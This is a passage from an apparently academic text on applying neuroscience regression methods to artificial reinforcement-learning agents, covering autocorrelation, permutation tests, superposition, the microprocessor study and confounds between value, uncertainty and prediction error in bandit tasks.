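Researchers can run the same regressions on an artificial network as on a brain, but with much better data. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that they can observe the activity and connections of every unit at once, which no one can do even for the simplest animals. Some habits of brain imaging then become unnecessary or misleading, and a few new problems appear.

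| | Brain imaging | Artificial network | Change in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One slow signal per voxel, pooled over many neurons | The exact activation of every unit at every step | No response curve, but the researcher must pick the right step |
| Sample size | Tens of people with a few hundred trials each | Almost unlimited trials | Effect size on held-out data replaces the p-value |
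| Ground truth | Value and prediction error inferred from a model | Value output and training error available directly | The training error may be in no activation |
| Anatomy | Corresponding regions across people | No matching units across networks | Comparison by layer, subspace or function |
| Location of a signal | Clusters of neighbouring voxels | Often a direction across many units | Single units are a poor starting point |
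| Experiment | Each history happens once, and interventions are coarse | Any history can be rerun, and any unit edited | Direct tests with matched histories |

### Measurement

A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, and the scanner measures something close to their combined activity. This can hide a signal. If half the neurons in a voxel fire more when relative uncertainty rises and the other half fire less by the same amount, their total activity doesn't change. Pooling can also make a signal easier to find. If each of 100 neurons has a correlation of 0.1 with relative uncertainty, and the rest of its variance is independent noise, their average has a correlation of 0.71, because averaging removes most of the noise and leaves the signal.

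Recording each unit of an artificial network separately keeps opposite responses from cancelling out, as they can in a brain scan. But testing units one at a time can miss a weak signal shared across many units that a scanner would pick up. Running a decoding regression on the whole layer reduces this risk.

A network also has no haemodynamic delay, so the regression doesn't need a response curve, but it still has to use activations from the right step. In the agents that Wang and colleagues trained, the reward from one trial enters the network as an input on the next. The activations that produce the choice on trial t therefore can't contain that trial's prediction error, δ(t), and the encoding regression has to use δ(t−1) instead. Because the network receives the last reward and makes its next choice in the same step, any signals for learning from that reward and for exploring next are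 present together, and timing alone can't separate them.

### Sample size

The test that Wang and colleagues gave their agent came to 30,000 trials. For a correlation r over n independent trials, the t-statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 30,000 trials, a correlation of 0.019 gives p < 0.001, although it corresponds to only 0.04% of the variance. With a million trials, a correlation of 0.0033 is enough. Nearly every unit in a small recurrent network will pass such a test, because the units and uncertainty all depend on the same few inputs. The trials also aren't independent, because both uncertainty and many activations change gradually during a bandit.

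A more useful measure is the share of variance that the regression explains in data it was not fitted to:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the activation (or, in decoding, the variable), ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average. A useless regression has an R² of about zero or below, no matter how many trials are added. To assess a signal of relative uncertainty, the researcher can add relative uncertainty to a regression that already contains value, reward, choice and trial number, and check how much R² rises.

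The choice of held-out data matters. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, recorded a network of 512 recurrent units that controlled an animal-like agent foraging in a simulated landscape. They fitted decoders of the agent's position on the first 75% of each episode, tested them on the last 25%, and compared the error with a baseline that used only average displacement. The same split would work badly for decoding uncertainty in a bandit. Uncertainty is high at the beginning and low at the end, so the decoder would be tested on a range it had hardly seen. Researchers can avoid this problem by holding out whole bandits.

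An R² is also easier to interpret in a network. If the model variables explain 5% of the variance in a voxel's signal, much of the rest may be scanner noise. A network with fixed weights and no built-in randomness has no such noise. If the variables explain 5% of the variance in a unit's activation, the other 95% also comes from the inputs the network has received, so the unit mostly tracks something other than those variables.

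Running more trials does not make up for having only one network. All 30,000 trials come from the same agent, much like a very long scan of one person. To draw conclusions about agents trained in a certain way, a researcher has to train several of them from different random seeds (numbers that determine the starting weights and other chance events in training) and treat each network as one participant. A p-value calculated across networks is useful again. For example, if an effect has the same sign in all ten networks, a sign test gives p = 0.002.

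### Ground truth

An agent's critic usually predicts all the reward still to come, so its value estimate may differ from the value in the choice regression. If an arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.75 and the agent always chooses it, the expected reward from the next pull stays at 0.75, but the expected undiscounted total falls from 7.5 with ten pulls left to 3.75 with five left. A unit that follows the critic's output may therefore be tracking the number of remaining trials more than the quality of the arm.

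The researcher can also record the prediction error that the training code computes, but this error may not appear in any of the network's activations, as in the backgammon program that Botvinick and colleagues describe. The error includes the value of the next state, which the network estimates only when it processes that state. By then, the network could compute the error itself only if it received the reward as an input and still stored its previous value estimate. A network that has no memory and receives only the current state meets neither condition. If a regression can still predict the training error from that network's activations, it must be using something correlated with the error, such as a type of state in which surprises are common.

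If a recurrent agent computes a prediction error in its activations, that error may differ from the one in the training code. Regressing the activations on both the training error and the ideal observer's error is worthwhile because the two can differ.

### Comparing networks from different seeds

Brain-imaging software can align people's brains because the same regions lie in roughly the same places. Hidden units have no fixed places, since swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer of 48 units, the size that Wang and colleagues used, has 48! equivalent arrangements, or about 10⁶¹. The random seed determines which arrangement training produces, so unit 17 in one network need not correspond to unit 17 in another, and averaging their regression coefficients is meaningless. Renumbering the units would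 not always solve the problem, because one network may use three units to represent a variable that another spreads over thirty.

The simplest alternative is to compare layers. The researcher measures how well each one predicts relative uncertainty on held-out bandits and checks whether the same layer does best in every network.

A second option is to compare subspaces, the sets of directions in which activations vary. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes similarity scores that work for any two networks performing the same task, whatever their size. For one such score, a researcher feeds identical histories to both networks and measures, within each network, the distance between the activation patterns for every pair of trials. The score is the correlation between the two sets of distances, so units don't have to be matched between the networks. This score can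 still mislead, because Lindsay cites a study of recurrent networks in which the distances depended partly on features of the networks unrelated to their function. Comparing how the activations changed over time gave more consistent results.

The researcher can also compare function by checking whether removing the uncertainty signal changes choices in the same way in each network. This comparison is the most relevant to the question of what drives exploration, and networks can match on it even when their signals lie in different layers. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it is still an open question whether separately trained networks generally develop similar structures, so a map of one network is best treated as a result about that network only.

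### Superposition

The mixing of signals within single units, which sparse autoencoders try to undo, can arise because a network represents more features than it has units. Researchers call this superposition. It works if few of the features are active at the same time. Two units can represent three features, for example, if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

f₁: (1, 0)  f₂: (−1/2, √3/2)  f₃: (−1/2, −√3/2)

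The activations of the two units are then

h₁ = f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2

h₂ = (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. When only f₂ is active, with a strength of 1, this gives 1 for f₂ and −1/2 for each of the others. Replacing negative numbers with zero recovers the features exactly. When all three are equally active, both units are at zero, so the information is lost.

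Suppose that f₂ stands for high relative uncertainty and that the three features are independent and vary equally. Unit 2 correlates with f₂ at 0.71, and a researcher who tested only that variable might call it an uncertainty unit. But unit 2 also correlates with f₃, at −0.71. If the researcher sets unit 2 to zero, f₂ and f₃ produce identical inputs to the next layer. Any change in the agent's choices could come from the loss of either feature.

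Larger layers can represent far more features. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so the layer can represent many more than 512 features with little interference, as long as few are active together.

Superposition is probably less of a problem for total uncertainty, because total uncertainty has some value on every trial and would constantly interfere with any feature that shared its direction. A small network trained only on bandits may also need fewer features than it has units. Even then, a variable can lie along a direction that involves all the units, because ordinary training does not tie each variable to a single unit.

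Evidence from other tasks also suggests caution about single units. Lindsay reviews studies of artificial networks in which strong tuning of individual units mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and sometimes accompanied worse performance. It makes sense to start with the whole layer, find the direction that carries the variable, and examine single units only if a few of them account for most of that direction.

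### Rerunning the same network

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) argues that access to all of a network's units and connections makes almost any experiment possible. For exploration signals, the most useful experiment may be to give the same network two histories that differ in only one variable. The network can start each history from the same initial state, whereas a person would remember the first during the second.

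With the settings of the worked example, one pull that pays 6 gives an arm a mean of 5.45 and a standard deviation of 3.02. Four pulls that pay 5.59 each give the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.56. The researcher feeds the network one history with the single pull on arm A and the four pulls on arm B, and another with the arms exchanged. Value difference, total uncertainty (3.40) and trial number are the same in both, while relative uncertainty changes from 1.45 to −1.45. Any difference between the two sets of activations must come from relative uncertainty or from something else that the exchange reverses. Reordering the pulls can keep the last arm chosen the same, but the number of pulls of each arm can't be kept the same, because it determines the uncertainty in this task. Separating the effect of pull count from that of uncertainty requires a task where the arms have different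 amounts of noise or the payoffs drift.

These histories also have to be ones that the agent's own choices could plausibly produce. Otherwise, its activations may be unlike any that occur in normal play. Once a candidate signal has passed this kind of test, the researcher can ablate or steer it and see whether exploration changes.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Full access to a system does not guarantee understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Jonas and Kording used an accurate simulation to get the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They wanted to see whether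 the methods would reveal the chip's design, in which one part decodes instructions, another does arithmetic, and registers store numbers.

Yuri Lazebnik anticipated the idea in a 2002 essay, where he asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, sums up the biologist's method as taking a hundred radios, cutting one transistor out of each, and looking for a buzzing noise that is statistically significant across radios.

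Jonas and Kording did much the same with the chip, forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether each of three games still produced its first image. This had no effect for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 186 were necessary for just one. Those 186 carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". A researcher could make the same mistake with an agent, because a unit whose removal stops exploration may have a much more general function, such as storing the last action.

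Jonas and Kording also measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen, which is close to an encoding regression with one variable. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed were not directly related to it. They suggest that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. Similarly, a unit in an agent playing a bandit could seem to follow uncertainty only because both change over the trials.

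Averaging activity over regions of the chip, to imitate electrode recordings and fMRI, produced region-specific rhythms similar to those of real brains. But in the chip these rhythms are by-products, and an observer can learn little from them about how information flows.

Jonas and Kording then reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and correlated these with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some components matched the clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip does use these signals, but finding them does not explain how it computes. The matches are also less impressive than they sound, because six components and 25 signals allow 150 correlations, and Jonas and Kording chose the number of components by hand to get the most interpretable results.

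Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the same chip to measure how well correlation reveals which transistors affect which others. To find the true effects, they perturbed each transistor whose activity pattern was distinct and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one period, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs had a causal connection. They then ranked the pairs by correlation and scored the ranking by average precision. This score is 1 if every causal pair comes first, and about 0.01 for a random order when causal pairs are this rare. Correlation scored 0.13 for Donkey Kong. A neural network trained on perturbations of one half of the chip scored 0.48 on the other half.

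Correlation is much better than guessing but still a poor guide to causes, even with perfect recordings. Wang and Kording also found that effects depend on timing. Perturbing one transistor changed many others at one moment but few or almost none at two earlier moments. Ablating a unit at only one step can therefore fail to show that it matters at other times.

### Replies to the microprocessor study

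Neuroscientists disagreed about the study when Jonas and Kording first presented it. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Anthony Zador largely agreed that current methods may never show how the brain computes, and Christof Koch welcomed the paper's "message of humility". Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains behave variably, have backup circuits, and change their connections as they learn, while a chip runs separate software on fixed hardware.

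Some of these objections are weaker for an artificial agent. An agent with fixed weights can be as repeatable as the chip. In other respects it is closer to a brain, because it stores what it has learned in its connections, and several units may be able to do the same job. An ablation may then have no effect because other units compensate, which makes a negative result harder to interpret than in the chip.

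Lindsay considers artificial networks a better test of neuroscience methods than a microprocessor, because they share more basic properties with brains. She also sees an advantage in nobody knowing beforehand how a trained network works, since researchers who already know the answer may be guided by it without noticing. For her, an analysis succeeds if it leads to a hypothesis that a new experiment on the network confirms.

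Jonas and Kording say that if they had known the chip contains circuits for addition, they could have searched for them, and that experiments isolating one computation would have made the lesions easier to interpret. Regression on exploration variables has both advantages, because the researcher starts with a theory of what the agent might compute, and a bandit task requires little besides learning values and choosing. But the theory also limits what the researcher can find. An agent that explores by some rule outside the theory may still have activations that correlate with relative uncertainty, and even with full access to its units, the researcher won't discover the mistake without testing a prediction that the actual rule would contradict.

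## Simulations that show when regression finds signals that are not there

In a simulation, the researcher decides what each neuron tracks and so knows what a regression should find. In 2018, such simulations cast doubt on a widely accepted result of model-based neuroscience, that neurons in the striatum encode the values of actions. Two signals that change slowly often correlate by chance, and a neuron that tracks one variable also correlates with any variable related to it. Both problems also affect regressions on artificial agents, because uncertainty changes slowly and depends on the same choices and rewards as value.

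### Random walks that look like values

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a learner that chose between two actions in four blocks of trials. In each block, one action produced a reward with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.1 or 0.9. They calculated the two action values from the learner's choices and rewards, as a researcher would for a real animal, and regressed the spike counts of simulated neurons on both values. Following common practice, they counted a neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients was significant at the 5% level. With two tests per neuron, slightly under 10% of neurons should pass by chance.

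The regression identified 42% of the simulated neurons that did follow one of the two values. It missed the others mainly because spike counts are noisy. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rate followed a random walk, meaning each trial's rate was the previous trial's rate plus a small random step. Nothing in the task affected these neurons, yet the regression classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, the same percentage as in the population made up entirely of action-value neurons.

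The standard t-test treats trials as independent, but the values drift as the learner learns, and the random walk drifts on its own. Each makes only a few large movements in a session, so some of them are likely to line up by chance. Longer sessions don't help, because the correlation between two such series does not shrink towards zero as trials are added, while the correlation needed for significance keeps falling. Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the share of false positives.

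The activity of real neurons also drifts. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein regressed unrelated neural recordings on action values from their simulated task. The regression classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, along with 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% of neurons from the basal ganglia of rats. Prominent studies of the striatum had reported proportions between 10% and 40%. *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, in The Transmitter, describes a satirical study in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

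### How many trials a slow signal is worth

A formula from 1935 gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace it to the statistician Maurice Bartlett. If a and b are the correlations of the two series with themselves one trial earlier, N trials carry as much information about the correlation between them as

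N_eff = N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

independent trials. For a session of 200 trials this gives:

| Autocorrelation of both series | Effective number of trials | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.63 |

With autocorrelations of 0.95, a unit that shares a quarter of its variance with uncertainty (r = 0.5) would not pass the significance test. The 30,000 test trials of the recurrent agent that Wang and colleagues trained would count as about 1,540 independent trials, which raises the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level from 0.011 to 0.05.

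The formula contains the product of a and b, so all 200 trials count if either series has no autocorrelation. Randomising just one series from trial to trial is therefore enough.

Afyouni and colleagues found false correlations in brain scans of people at rest. They correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with 114 regions in another person's, where no real relationship could exist. About 35% of the regions were significant under the ordinary test, compared with 2.6% after a more general correction for autocorrelation.

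Bartlett's formula assumes that the two series are unrelated and that the autocorrelation of each decays at a constant rate. The effect of past steps in a random walk never decays, so for two random walks a and b are both 1 and N_eff is zero. The formula is useful as a warning, but an actual test has to make fewer assumptions.

### Tests that allow for slow change

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable over 200 trials. Ordinary multiple regression found a significant relationship between them in all 1,000 simulations. Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of the whole experiment, with the same regression weights each time, so a good fit across the trials of one session does not establish a correlation.

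Session permutation applies this definition directly:

1. Within each session, measure how strongly the activity is related to the variable, for example by the R² of a regression, and add up the results.
2. Pair the activity from each session with the variable from a randomly chosen other session, and calculate the same sum.
3. Repeat this for many random pairings.
4. Take as the p-value the share of pairings, including the true one, that give a sum at least as large as the true pairing does.

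Both series keep their slow drift, so the shuffled pairings show how strong a relationship drift alone can produce. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the same idea to single neurons. They regressed each neuron's activity on the action values from its own session and on those from all the other sessions, then compared the t-values. About 10% of the random-walk neurons now passed, as expected by chance, but the test identified only 29% of the true action-value neurons instead of 42%. They also reanalysed recordings of 214 neurons from the basal ganglia of rats. With a threshold of p < 0.01, ordinary regression classified 32% of them as action-value neurons, while the permutation test classified 3.6%. About 2% would pass by chance. They concluded that drift might explain much or all of the apparent value signal in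 these recordings.

If the experimenter generated the variable at random, an even better test is what Harris calls the pseudosession method. The experimenter draws new sequences from the same random rule and checks whether the real sequence fits the activity better than the new ones do. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, used this method in mice that had to report whether an image appeared on the left or the right. The probability of each side switched between 0.2 and 0.8 after random numbers of trials. For each new sequence, they recalculated what an ideal observer would have believed about the current probability. They could decode this belief from 73 of 242 brain regions at p < 0.05. When signals change slowly, the right baseline for R² can be well above zero. In one recording, the decoder had an R² of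 0.35, but the median for the pseudosessions was 0.07, so they reported a corrected value of 0.28.

A time-shift test needs only one session. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, cut r trials from each end of one series and slide the other past it, by up to r trials in either direction. They calculate the correlation at each of the 2r + 1 positions and count the positions, B, where it is at least as strong as at the original alignment (which counts as one of them). The result is significant at the 5% level if

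u = B/(r + 1) ≤ 0.05

With r = 19, the original alignment must beat all 38 shifted ones. The denominator is r + 1 rather than 2r + 1 because neighbouring shifts are nearly identical, so they don't provide independent comparisons. Yuan and Shou prove that the false-positive rate doesn't exceed the chosen level if one of the series is stationary, meaning its probability distribution doesn't change over time. In Harris's simulations, an equivalent test had false-positive rates of 2.7% and 2.9%.

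Uncertainty falls from the first trial to the last in every ordinary bandit, so it is not stationary. Time shifts are better suited to a bandit with drifting payoffs, after the first few trials. The test can also miss a relationship that involves a delay. Yuan and Shou recommend shifting one series by the expected delay beforehand, but choosing the delay from the same data would make the test invalid. If an agent receives each reward as an input on the next trial, the researcher knows from the design that the delay is one trial.

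Several popular methods inflated the rate of false positives in Harris's simulations. Circular shifting moves the end of a series to its beginning, which creates a sudden jump that real data do not contain. Fourier phase randomisation keeps the strength of each frequency in a series and scrambles its timing, but it also forces the end of the series to meet its beginning. Another method is to remove the autocorrelation with a first-order autoregressive model, which predicts each trial from the one before, and then run an ordinary test on what is left.

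Cross-validation did not solve the problem either. When Harris held out randomly chosen trials, the unrelated neurons improved predictions of the behavioural variable in 100% of simulations. Holding out blocks of consecutive trials lowered the rate to 54% for a variable that switched between two levels and 92% for one that changed gradually. Holding out whole bandits is safer, because a chance correlation in one bandit will not recur in the next.

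### The reply from the recording laboratories

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), Shin, Jang and colleagues reanalysed 383 sessions of their earlier recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus of 27 rats. The rats had chosen between two sides of a maze in four blocks of trials with different reward probabilities.

Shin and colleagues first simulated neurons that had nothing to do with the task but matched the autocorrelation of the recorded ones. Ordinary regression classified more than 10% of the simulated neurons as action-value neurons, although the criterion should have let through only 5%. Adding the neuron's own spike counts on the previous three trials as predictors reduced the proportion to chance level.

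They then tried four tests that use artificial data, and each gave about 5% false positives on the simulated neurons. One was session permutation. In another, they fitted a reinforcement learning model to each rat, simulated new sessions with it, and used the values from those sessions for comparison. This extends the pseudosession method to variables that depend on the animal's own choices, which an experimenter can't redraw directly. The other two used versions of Fourier phase randomisation.

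In the real recordings, the surrogate-agent and Fourier tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every region except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found fewer, but still more than chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. The better side always switched at the start of a block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A true value neuron would therefore correlate with the values from another session, so it could fail the test.

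This criticism of session permutation is fair, and it makes the test's positive results more convincing because it mainly explains missed signals rather than false ones. However, Harris warns that differences between animals can produce a correlation when sessions come from several animals, as they did here.

The Fourier tests are weaker evidence. According to Yuan and Shou, the general version is valid for a stationary process with normally distributed values, or for an invertible transformation of such a process. The simulated neurons of Shin and colleagues nearly met this condition. Their underlying firing rate had an autocorrelation of 0.8 from one trial to the next, which falls to 0.11 after ten trials, while a random walk drifts without limit. Shin and colleagues and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested their methods on different kinds of drift, which may also explain why adding previous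 spike counts worked for the first group but not the second. A session of a few hundred trials is too short to show which kind of drift real neurons have.

Drift is therefore unlikely to explain all value-related activity in the striatum. How much it explains is still unclear and may differ between recordings, since the two groups analysed different ones. The groups also disagree about whether the remaining activity represents action values or a related variable, such as the animal's readiness to choose one side.

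### Running the tests on an artificial agent

These tests are easier to run and more powerful on an artificial agent. A researcher doesn't need a fitted model to create surrogate sessions, because the agent can play thousands of new bandits with the same weights. Session permutation and the surrogate-agent test then become the same test, which compares a unit's activations in one bandit with the uncertainty from that bandit and from many others.

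The comparison also catches units that only count trials. A regression on such a unit will predict uncertainty well even in held-out bandits. But under permutation, the unit will match the uncertainty from any other bandit as well as it matches the uncertainty from its own, so it will fail the test. A unit that tracks the actual uncertainty should do better in its own bandit, because it can reflect which arms the agent pulled there and when.

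As in the rat experiment, a true signal can fail the permutation test because it varies too little. If the agent samples two arms in almost the same order in every bandit, total uncertainty follows nearly the same path each time, and the test can't distinguish it from a signal that only tracks elapsed time. Varying the number of early pulls of each arm across bandits makes the paths differ.

Passing a permutation test shows only that the activations and the variable are related. The test is easy to pass in a recurrent agent, because a unit that stores the last reward would pass for value, prediction error and probably uncertainty. The test also doesn't show that training produced the signal. To check that, researchers compare the agent with untrained networks and use control tasks.

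### Value and uncertainty

An agent that prefers the better arm pulls it more often and so becomes less uncertain about its value. With the settings of the worked example, 16 pulls of arm A and 4 of arm B give standard deviations of 0.79 and 1.56. Relative uncertainty (A minus B) is then −0.77, and the value difference is probably positive because the agent pulled A more often. A unit that responds only to the value difference will therefore correlate negatively with relative uncertainty.

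Entering both variables in one regression helps, but the estimates become less precise. If two predictors correlate at r, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of

1/√(1 − r²)

When two regressors correlate at r = 0.9, their standard errors are about 2.3 times larger than if they were uncorrelated, so the regression needs more than five times as many trials for the same precision. In the brain-imaging study by Muller and colleagues, uncertainty correlated with the value of the chosen arm at −0.93, which made the factor 2.7. Researchers studying an artificial agent can usually run the extra trials.

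More trials do not remove a false uncertainty signal if the researcher's version of value is slightly wrong. Suppose a unit tracks the agent's own value estimate exactly and does not respond to uncertainty. The agent's estimate correlates with uncertainty at −0.9 and with the researcher's version at 0.95, and the researcher's errors are unrelated to uncertainty. With all variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the regression gives a coefficient of 0.67 for value and −0.33 for uncertainty. Adding uncertainty raises R² from 0.90 to 0.93. The fit improves only because uncertainty correlates with the part of the agent's estimate that the researcher's version does not predict.

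When value and uncertainty are strongly correlated, a small rise in R² is weak evidence for an uncertainty signal. The researcher can check how much the result changes with other plausible estimates of value, such as those from an ideal observer, a fitted learning model or the agent's own value output.

Slow change makes the problem harder, since a test then has to deal with both drift and a correlated variable. Harris outlines an approximate test for this case. Applied to an agent, it starts by taking the activations hᵢ of a unit in bandit i and removing everything that a linear regression on the value estimates from bandits i and j can explain. The researcher then calculates how much better the remainder hᵢⱼ correlates with the relative uncertainty from its own bandit than with that from bandit j, and averages over all j:

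Gᵢ = average of [corr(RUᵢ, hᵢⱼ) − corr(RUⱼ, hᵢⱼ)]

If the unit has no relationship with relative uncertainty beyond what value explains, Gᵢ averages zero across bandits, which a t-test can check. This test handles the drift, but errors in the value estimates can still make its result wrong.

### Policy that passes for value

Policy is the probability with which an agent chooses each action. An agent can learn a good policy without calculating any values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner with a single internal number W, which determined the probability P of choosing action 1:

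P = 1/(1 + e^(−W))

change in W = α(2R − 1)(a − P)

Here α is a learning rate, R is 1 if the learner received a reward and 0 if it did not, and a is 1 if it chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner becomes more likely to repeat an action after a reward and less likely after no reward, without ever estimating what either action is worth.

They then fitted a value-learning model to its choices and regressed the spike counts of simulated neurons that followed P on the estimated action values. The regression classified 38% of these policy neurons as action-value neurons. P rises with the value of action 1 and falls with the value of action 2, so both coefficients should differ from zero. But spike counts are noisy, so often only one coefficient was significant. Classifying such a neuron as an action-value neuron assumes that the other coefficient is zero, which a nonsignificant result does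 not establish. Including the choice itself as a predictor only reduced the misclassified share to 36%.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose regressing activity on the sum and the difference of the two action values. A policy neuron should follow only the difference. A state-value neuron, which tracks the overall value of the situation, should follow only the sum, and an action-value neuron should follow both. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated if the two values have equal variance. In their simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons.

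Shin and colleagues analyzed their recordings using the sums and differences of action values. Most action-value neurons also followed the sum or the difference. Depending on the region, between 0% and 22.7% followed neither significantly, although this again relies on the absence of a significant result. In the ventral striatum and four frontal regions, sums and differences were more strongly represented than separate action values. The evidence fits a mixture of value-related signals better than a population of neurons that each encode the value of one action. More recently, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* also focused on these combinations, measuring relative value and state value in the striatum after subtracting what the regression explains in pseudosessions.

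In an artificial agent without noise, both coefficients of a policy unit will be significant with enough trials, so their sizes are more informative than their p-values. An exploring agent's policy depends on uncertainty as well as value, so a policy unit can also be mistaken for an uncertainty unit. The choice regression can help distinguish the two. If w₃ is small, a unit that tracks the agent's leaning towards arm A should have coefficients on value difference and relative uncertainty in about the ratio w₁ to w₂, whereas a unit that tracks only relative uncertainty should have a coefficient near zero on value difference.

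### Reward that passes for prediction error

A signal that only follows reward can pass for a prediction error in an artificial agent, as it can in a brain scan. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, as they do when an arm pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the expected values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between reward and prediction error is then

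0.5/√(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.93

If the expectations are accurate, so that arms with higher estimates really do pay more, the correlation is still 0.92.

Including value and prediction error in the same regression doesn't settle the matter, because reward is exactly the sum of the two. A pure reward unit will have a coefficient of 1 on each, and a researcher who looks only at the coefficient for prediction error will count it as a success. The stricter test described for brain scans, which enters reward and expectation as separate predictors, avoids this as long as the researcher leaves prediction error out. (A regression can't estimate separate coefficients for all three.) The pattern of coefficients then distinguishes four signals, up to an overall scale:

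| What the unit tracks | Coefficient on reward | Coefficient on expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Expectation before the reward | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction error | 1 | −1 |
| Expectation after the reward | α | 1 − α |

The last row follows from the learning rule, which sets the updated value to Q + α(r − Q), or equivalently αr + (1 − α)Q. When the learning rate α is high, the updated value is therefore almost impossible to tell from the reward r. After the first pull in the worked example, α is 0.909, so the updated value is about 0.91r + 0.09Q.

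A prediction-error unit's coefficients on reward and expectation should also be about equal in size. But errors in the researcher's estimate of expectation tend to pull the expectation coefficient towards zero, so its sign is more reliable than its size. The sign can still mislead, because a unit that compares each reward with the previous one will also show a negative coefficient on expectation, which rises after a high reward. Researchers can test for this by adding the previous reward to the regression.

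### Tasks that separate the variables

Designing a task in which the variables hardly correlate is better than trying to separate their effects afterwards. For action values, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommend mixing several contexts at random. They simulated a task with four contexts, each marked by a colour and with its own fixed reward probabilities. The learner treated each context separately over a total of 400 trials. They then regressed activity in the last 200 trials on the true reward probabilities, which jump at random from trial to trial and so have no autocorrelation. This identified 59% of action-value neurons and 8.5% of random-walk neurons, where chance was 9.5%. Regressing on the learner's estimated values would have led to false detections again, because those values still change slowly.

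This design works well only once learning is nearly complete, when little uncertainty is left. To study exploration, the researcher has to vary uncertainty directly while the agent is still learning. Tomov and colleagues did this with safe and risky labels, which set each arm's uncertainty independently of its average payoff.

Another option is to force the agent to pull one arm once and the other eight times before it may choose freely, with the arm that gets the extra pulls chosen at random. With the settings of the worked example, the arm pulled once then has a standard deviation of 3.02 and the other has one of 1.11, whichever arm is better. If payoffs are symmetrical around the agent's starting estimate, relative uncertainty is uncorrelated with value difference at the first free choice. Later choices gradually restore the correlation, so the first one is the most useful. The agent should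 also experience forced pulls during training, because otherwise its activations may be unusual when they occur.

Even with forced pulls, separating uncertainty from the number of pulls requires drifting payoffs or arms with different amounts of noise. If the noise differs, an agent can be more uncertain about a noisy arm after ten pulls than about a steady arm after two, but it has to know which arm is noisy, from a label or from experience.

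The task should vary expectations as widely as possible to separate reward from prediction error. If expectation varies independently of reward and has the same standard deviation, the correlation between reward and prediction error falls from 0.93 to 0.71. A convenient way to vary expectations is to show a cue before each pull that predicts a high or low average payoff. Occasional low payoffs after a high cue, and high payoffs after a low one, are especially informative because a unit that encodes reward and a unit that encodes prediction error then respond most differently.

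## Regression studies of recurrent agents and the controls they need

These tests suit recurrent agents because such agents keep what they learn about a new task in their hidden state, the activations they carry from one step to the next. Several studies have compared this hidden state with the variables of a learning model or an ideal observer. They recover value, position, task identity, or a full belief from which one could calculate uncertainty. None fits a regression to relative or total uncertainty itself, and few include all the baselines such a regression would need.

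### Evidence from choices

Wang and colleagues trained one agent on a two-armed bandit whose arms gave rewards with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p jumped rarely in some episodes and often in others. Old rewards go out of date sooner in volatile episodes, so a good learner gives more weight to new ones. To test whether the agent did this, they fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which updates value to Q + α(r − Q) with a constant learning rate α, to the agent's choices in blocks of ten episodes with the same volatility. A separate learning rate for each block fit the choices better than one shared rate, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and the fitted rates were higher in volatile episodes. As a check, they ran the same analysis on the choices of a Rescorla-Wagner learner with α = 0.5 and found that separate rates brought no benefit.

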